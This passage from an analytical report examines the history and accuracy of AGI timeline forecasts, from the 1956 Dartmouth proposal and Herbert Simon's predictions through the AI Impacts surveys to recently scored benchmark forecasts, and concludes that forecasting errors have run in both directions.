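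People who think AGI is hard but on its way expected quick gains with gaps remaining, and that is what happened. They deserve little credit for this, because that prediction fits a wide range of outcomes. Hassabis's forecast of AGI within five years and Legg's 65% estimate for 2028 could more easily turn out to be wrong.

Those who say AGI is already here should expect today's best systems to succeed at most new tasks that people can do. Results on the hidden games support this, but the rejected research papers and Epoch AI's work trial don't. Brockman could answer that OpenAI's definition requires only that a system outperform people in most economically valuable work. GDPval results for Astra, published alongside its failures, would be a good start to finding out whether Astra does.

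## Whether researchers underestimate or overestimate the difficulty

In 2011 Legg told readers of the forum LessWrong that human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and he still named that year in September 2026. Most people who have forecast AGI have had to change their dates. If they had nearly always moved the dates later, that would suggest researchers underestimate the difficulty.

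A forecaster can get a date wrong by misjudging how hard a task is or how fast the effort will grow. Until about 2010, the computation used to train the largest AI systems doubled roughly every 20 months. After that, it doubled about every six months. Suppose someone in 2010 correctly judged that a task needed a training run a million times larger than any so far, which is about 20 doublings. At the old rate that would take 33 years, so they would have forecast 2043. At the new rate it took ten years, so their forecast would have been 23 years too late even though they judged the difficulty correctly.

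Someone else might have thought the task needed only 64 times as much computation, or six doublings. Assuming the old rate of doubling, they would have correctly forecast 2020 despite underestimating the difficulty by a factor of about 16,000. A correct date is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster understood the problem.

### Optimists and pessimists before 1974

The main forecast in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop was fairly modest, despite the proposal's reputation for wild optimism. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote that ten people working for a summer could make a significant advance on one or more problems, such as getting machines to use language or form concepts. Their bigger mistake was to think that a lack of good programs held the field back more than a lack of computing power. A leading computer of 1955 did about 10,000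 calculations a second. At that speed, the neural network that learned to classify ImageNet photographs in 2012 would have taken more than a million years to train.

Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, was much bolder. In a 1957 talk based on work with Allen Newell, he made four forecasts for the next ten years.

| Forecast for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
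| A computer will discover and prove an important theorem | Arguably in 1996, when a program solved the Robbins problem |
| A computer will write music that critics value | Hard to judge, though in 1997 a program's imitation of Bach fooled an audience |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs | It hasn't happened |

The first two took about four times as long as Simon expected. A chess program of 1957 examined roughly five positions a second, and 40 years later Deep Blue examined about 200 million. That 40-million-fold increase works out to one doubling every 19 months. At that pace, a computer in 1967 would have examined about 400 positions a second. Simon was counting on rules of thumb to make up for slow machines, so he misjudged how hard it was to find good enough rules. In 1965 he went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to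 do any work a man can do.

In the same year, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published the best-known early attack on such claims, a RAND Corporation report called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that people don't think by following explicit rules. An expert sees at once which few possibilities matter, using skills and background knowledge that nobody can write down in full. He concluded that easy successes on small problems would not lead to general intelligence, just as climbing a tree is no progress towards the moon.

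Dreyfus observed that chess programs of the time played badly, and in 1967 one of them beat him. But his main argument, which was about the limits of hand-written rules, held up for decades. Companies spent heavily in the 1980s on expert systems, programs made of such rules, and most of the market collapsed by the early 1990s. Dreyfus was largely right about that approach, but networks that learn from examples have since done much of what he said computers couldn't do with rules.

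In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. He concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities that made programs fail outside toy problems. He described the programs he reviewed fairly, but his report was a poor guide to the longer term because faster machines and better search methods made many of those problems manageable. The report also led funders to cut support for AI at most British universities. A pessimist can overestimate how hard a problem is and still be right that solving it will take a long time, if other people believe him and stop working on it.

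### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Famous examples may be unrepresentative, so in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala used a database of 257 statements about the future of AI, dating from 1950 onwards. They kept the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, reduced each to a single year, and recorded whether an expert had made the prediction.

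The predictions varied widely. The most common, made by more than a third of predictors, was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for a popular theory that people forecast AI for just before their own deaths, so that they might live to benefit from it.

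A forecast of about twenty years is convenient for the forecaster, because it is soon enough to interest people and late enough that nobody will hold them to it for a while. If people in every decade say "twenty years", most of them must be wrong, and we can learn little from their answers about how hard the problem is.

However, the study can't show whether predictors are too optimistic on average, because until AGI exists, only predictions that were too early can be proven wrong. No AGI existed in 2012, so every prediction that had come due was too early. A prediction of 2100 could not yet be proven wrong, even if AGI were to arrive in 2030. The database also left out sceptics who never named a date, and it probably contained too many striking forecasts, since people remember those.

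### The AI Impacts surveys

A survey avoids some of these problems by asking many researchers the same question at the same time. The research group AI Impacts has run four large surveys. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the latest, which the group conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. It received 2,052 answers and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

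In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues calculate their headline dates from survey answers in which each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. They fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average all the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. They do this for two questions: when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation.

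| Survey | Respondents | All tasks, 50% chance | All occupations, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 (45 years away) | 2136 (120 years) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 (38 years) | 2164 (142 years) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 (24 years) | 2116 (93 years) |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 (18 years) | 2098 (74 years) |

The forecast date for all tasks has moved earlier three times in a row, but this is weak evidence of bias. A steady drift would be a sign of bias because forecasters who know that they will choose an earlier date next year should choose it now. However, three moves in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four if each were equally likely to go either way. Nearly all of the change also came after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so one surprise could explain most of it. The forecast date for all occupations moved 28 years later before it moved earlier.

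For narrower tasks, by contrast, the 2022 and 2023 surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that researchers had forecast in 2016, and earlier dates for the other three. For the four jobs covered, researchers now expected machines to take longer than they had thought in 2016 to replace truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, but less time to replace AI researchers.

Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and forecasts based on computation have also moved to earlier dates. They think agreement between independent methods makes the shift more credible. But these methods aren't very independent, because forecasters read each other's forecasts and all saw the same language models improve.

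### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Researchers' forecast date for automating all occupations should therefore be no later than their date for all tasks, but it was 69 years later in 2023 and 56 years later in the 2024 survey.

Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that many individuals contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap comes from the questions and not from the people. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. They mention that only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, respondents also had to give dates for the four jobs and name another that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just pictured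 a surgeon, and then an even harder job, will probably choose a later date than people thinking of "tasks" in the abstract.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Researchers asked some respondents how likely it was that machines could do all tasks within 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked others how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years, and the second group's after 17.

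A third approach was to ask people what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they joined it, and to extrapolate from that rate. The median result was 19 years. The same survey gives estimates of 19, 24 or 93 years, depending on the question.

The choice of statistics matters too. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the 2023 questions about tasks and occupations, fits more flexible curves, and uses the median forecast instead of the mean. This moves the 50% date from 2047 to 2073. It also finds that people have reported the tasks result far more widely than the occupations result, which makes researchers seem more confident of early success than they are.

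Both questions set a higher standard than this report's definition of AGI, because they include physical work and require machines to be cheaper than people. The same researchers would presumably give earlier dates for a machine that only had to match people at cognitive tasks.

### Doubting a route while expecting the goal

Sceptics often cite a survey in a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. According to The Decoder, 67% of respondents worked in academia and 53% came from North America. Only 19% worked for companies, which train nearly all the largest models.

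Respondents were judging whether current approaches would lead to AGI, so someone who expects a new idea to produce it in 2032 would have joined the 76%, as would someone who thinks no machine could ever think. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague, since it may or may not include what developers add to language models next year. The survey predates most of the results of 2026.

In a later poll, the news site Cybernews asked researchers separately about AGI and the route to it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports answers from 103 researchers in October 2026. They were asked about a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for.

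| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
| Current methods might be enough | 26.2% |
| Current methods are enough | 19.4% |
| AGI already exists | 22.3% |
| AGI will arrive within two years | 24.3% |
| AGI will arrive in three to five years | 19.4% |
| Nobody can build AGI | 3.9% |

About 52% of the sample think AGI needs a breakthrough, while 3.9%, or four people, called it impossible. Even if all four also said it needs a breakthrough, at least 48.5% of the sample think AGI needs one and is possible. About 66% think AGI already exists or will within five years, so at least 18% must think this and also that it needs a breakthrough. The sample is small, so the exact shares could be well off, but the gap between 52% and 4% is too large to be an accident of sample size.

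The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters", who are people with a strong forecasting record. Under its demanding definition, AGI must beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's answers from April and May. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

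Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than the unconditional dates would be. If the chance of AGI this century is 80%, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which happens some time after 2050. The remaining 20% includes AGI arriving in 2110, and a world in which a capable system exists but the panel can't agree what to call it, so it isn't the probability that AGI is infeasible.

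The same panel had earlier considered three scenarios for 2030. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress, in which AI outdoes any software engineer and writes prize-worthy novels, and 28% to slow progress. The institute had asked what share of the panel would later say that each scenario fitted best, and a reader objected that it had misreported the answers as probabilities. An expert who was certain that a quarter of the panel would wrongly choose "rapid" should still have answered 25%.

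### Forecasts that people can already score

Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet, but many forecasts about benchmarks can already be checked. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores a year ahead. For MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, they expected about 13%, and the best model scored 50%. On a broad test of knowledge they expected 57%, and the result was 67%. The forecasters were slightly too optimistic about a third test, which measured whether image classifiers could resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

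In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts expected it in 2030. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. The experts were closer, but both groups overestimated how long it would take.

AI's progress in mathematics also contradicted one of AI Impacts' forecasts. In 2023, researchers expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a longstanding open problem. Within three years, AI had produced apparently new solutions to Erdős problems, but no AI system is known to have written a bestseller.

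Later forecasters did better, perhaps because they had learned from such mistakes. For Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a mostly junior group of AI professionals forecast several measures for the end of 2025. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, far more optimistic than AI Impacts' respondents. Their median forecast was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research, but they too had trouble with mathematics. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that OpenAI's o3 had beaten the median FrontierMath forecast a year early, by the end of 2024, if we count only the people who answered before OpenAI announced o3's score of 24%. Those who answered afterwards forecast much higher scores.

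Even people known for short timelines sometimes expected too much progress. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, in the same contest, its staff members Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo came 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. But Vollmer's worst result came from overestimating progress on SWE-bench Verified, and the other two made the same mistake on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Faulty questions may have held down scores on SWE-bench Verified. The list includes only staff who agreed to be named, so anyone who did badly could stay out of it.

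The group has revised its main forecast in both directions. Its December 2025 model put the full automation of coding about three years later than its April 2025 model had, mainly because the group now expected partly automated research to speed up progress less. It moved its dates earlier again in its April 2026 update.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, have also moved both ways. Grace and colleagues report that the site's median forecast for AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. In July 2026, the site's date for the first general AI system was October 2032. The expected wait was therefore about six years, the same as in 2025.

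### Why the errors go both ways

In 1966 Seymour Papert assigned a group of summer workers at MIT to build a significant part of a visual system. Computers didn't become good at recognising objects in ordinary photographs until about 2012. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, explained in the 1980s why people underestimate such problems. Evolution has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people see and walk without noticing how much computation it takes. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people find it hard partly because their brains aren't well suited to it. Researchers who judge difficulty by their own effort will therefore underestimate how hard it is to build capable robots and overestimate how hard it is to write programs that play chess or do algebra.

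This accounts for much of the record, including the summer project, the later dates for truck drivers and surgeons, and the repeated underestimates of AI progress in mathematics. It doesn't account for Simon, who was far too optimistic about chess, or for the overestimates of progress on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, whose tasks require no vision or manual skill.

Money and careers could bias people either way. The head of an AI company can raise more by promising AGI soon, and Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert does expect much less progress than the leaders of the top laboratories. An academic who can't afford a large training run has reason to hope that AGI depends on something other than scale. These incentives might explain people's views, but they don't show which group is mistaken. Scored forecasts are better evidence, and so far they support neither the boldest company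 leaders nor the median academic.

The researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys may differ from those who didn't. Only 15% of those contacted replied in 2023, and about 10% in 2024. AI Impacts tried to limit the problem by paying respondents and revealing little about the subject in advance. Only 7.6% of those who replied in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when AI would surpass people, so enthusiasts didn't dominate the sample. But the survey probably includes too few people from leading companies, because they now publish less.

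The choice of whom to survey has a similar effect. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey of several groups from 2012 and 2013. One group had attended conferences on AGI, which people who doubt that AGI is possible seldom attend. Its median date for a 50% chance of machines that could do most human jobs was 2040, compared with 2050 among the most-cited AI researchers.

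Definitions of AGI also shift, which changes which old forecasts look wrong. A 1998 prediction of AGI within 25 years would have come true by the loosest definition, which counts the language models of 2023 as general, but not by Google DeepMind's. When people stop counting chess or conversation as signs of intelligence once machines master them, past optimists look more mistaken than they would have by the standards of their own day.

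Forecasts of AI progress haven't consistently erred in one direction. Those from the 1950s and 1960s gave dates that were much too early. Between 2021 and 2025, most of the scored forecasts about mathematics gave dates that were too late, while those about programming and research tasks were mixed. Adding decades to every date to correct for the mistakes of the 1960s would have worked badly on recent benchmarks, and halving every estimate now could work just as badly for robots.

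### What surveys can say about infeasibility

AI Impacts' method can't represent the view that AGI is impossible. It normally fits a gamma distribution to each person's answers, and this curve always rises to 100% eventually. If someone who thinks AGI is probably infeasible gives a 5% chance within 10 years, 8% within 20 and 10% within 50, the method treats them as expecting AGI after a very long wait. The resulting dates may reasonably summarize when researchers expect AGI, but they can't show how many researchers think it will never be achieved.

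Few people choose "never" when surveys allow it as an answer. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, about 4% of respondents said the chance of human-level AI would never reach 50%. Almost the same share called AGI impossible in the Cybernews poll 13 years later. This is only weak evidence that AGI is feasible. Few people would spend a career in AI if they thought its largest goal was impossible, so the share would probably be low even if AGI were infeasible. Philosophers, biologists and physicists might answer differently, though most of them know less about what programs can do.

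Researchers' doubts about a particular route deserve more weight, because they have worked on it and seen where it fails. But even when a majority is right about a method, it can be wrong about what will replace it. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone hoping to get power from splitting atoms was talking moonshine. He was thinking of firing particles at nuclei one at a time, which used far more energy than it released. Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and then thought of a chain reaction, in which each split nucleus would release neutrons to split others. The first nuclear reactor ran nine years later.
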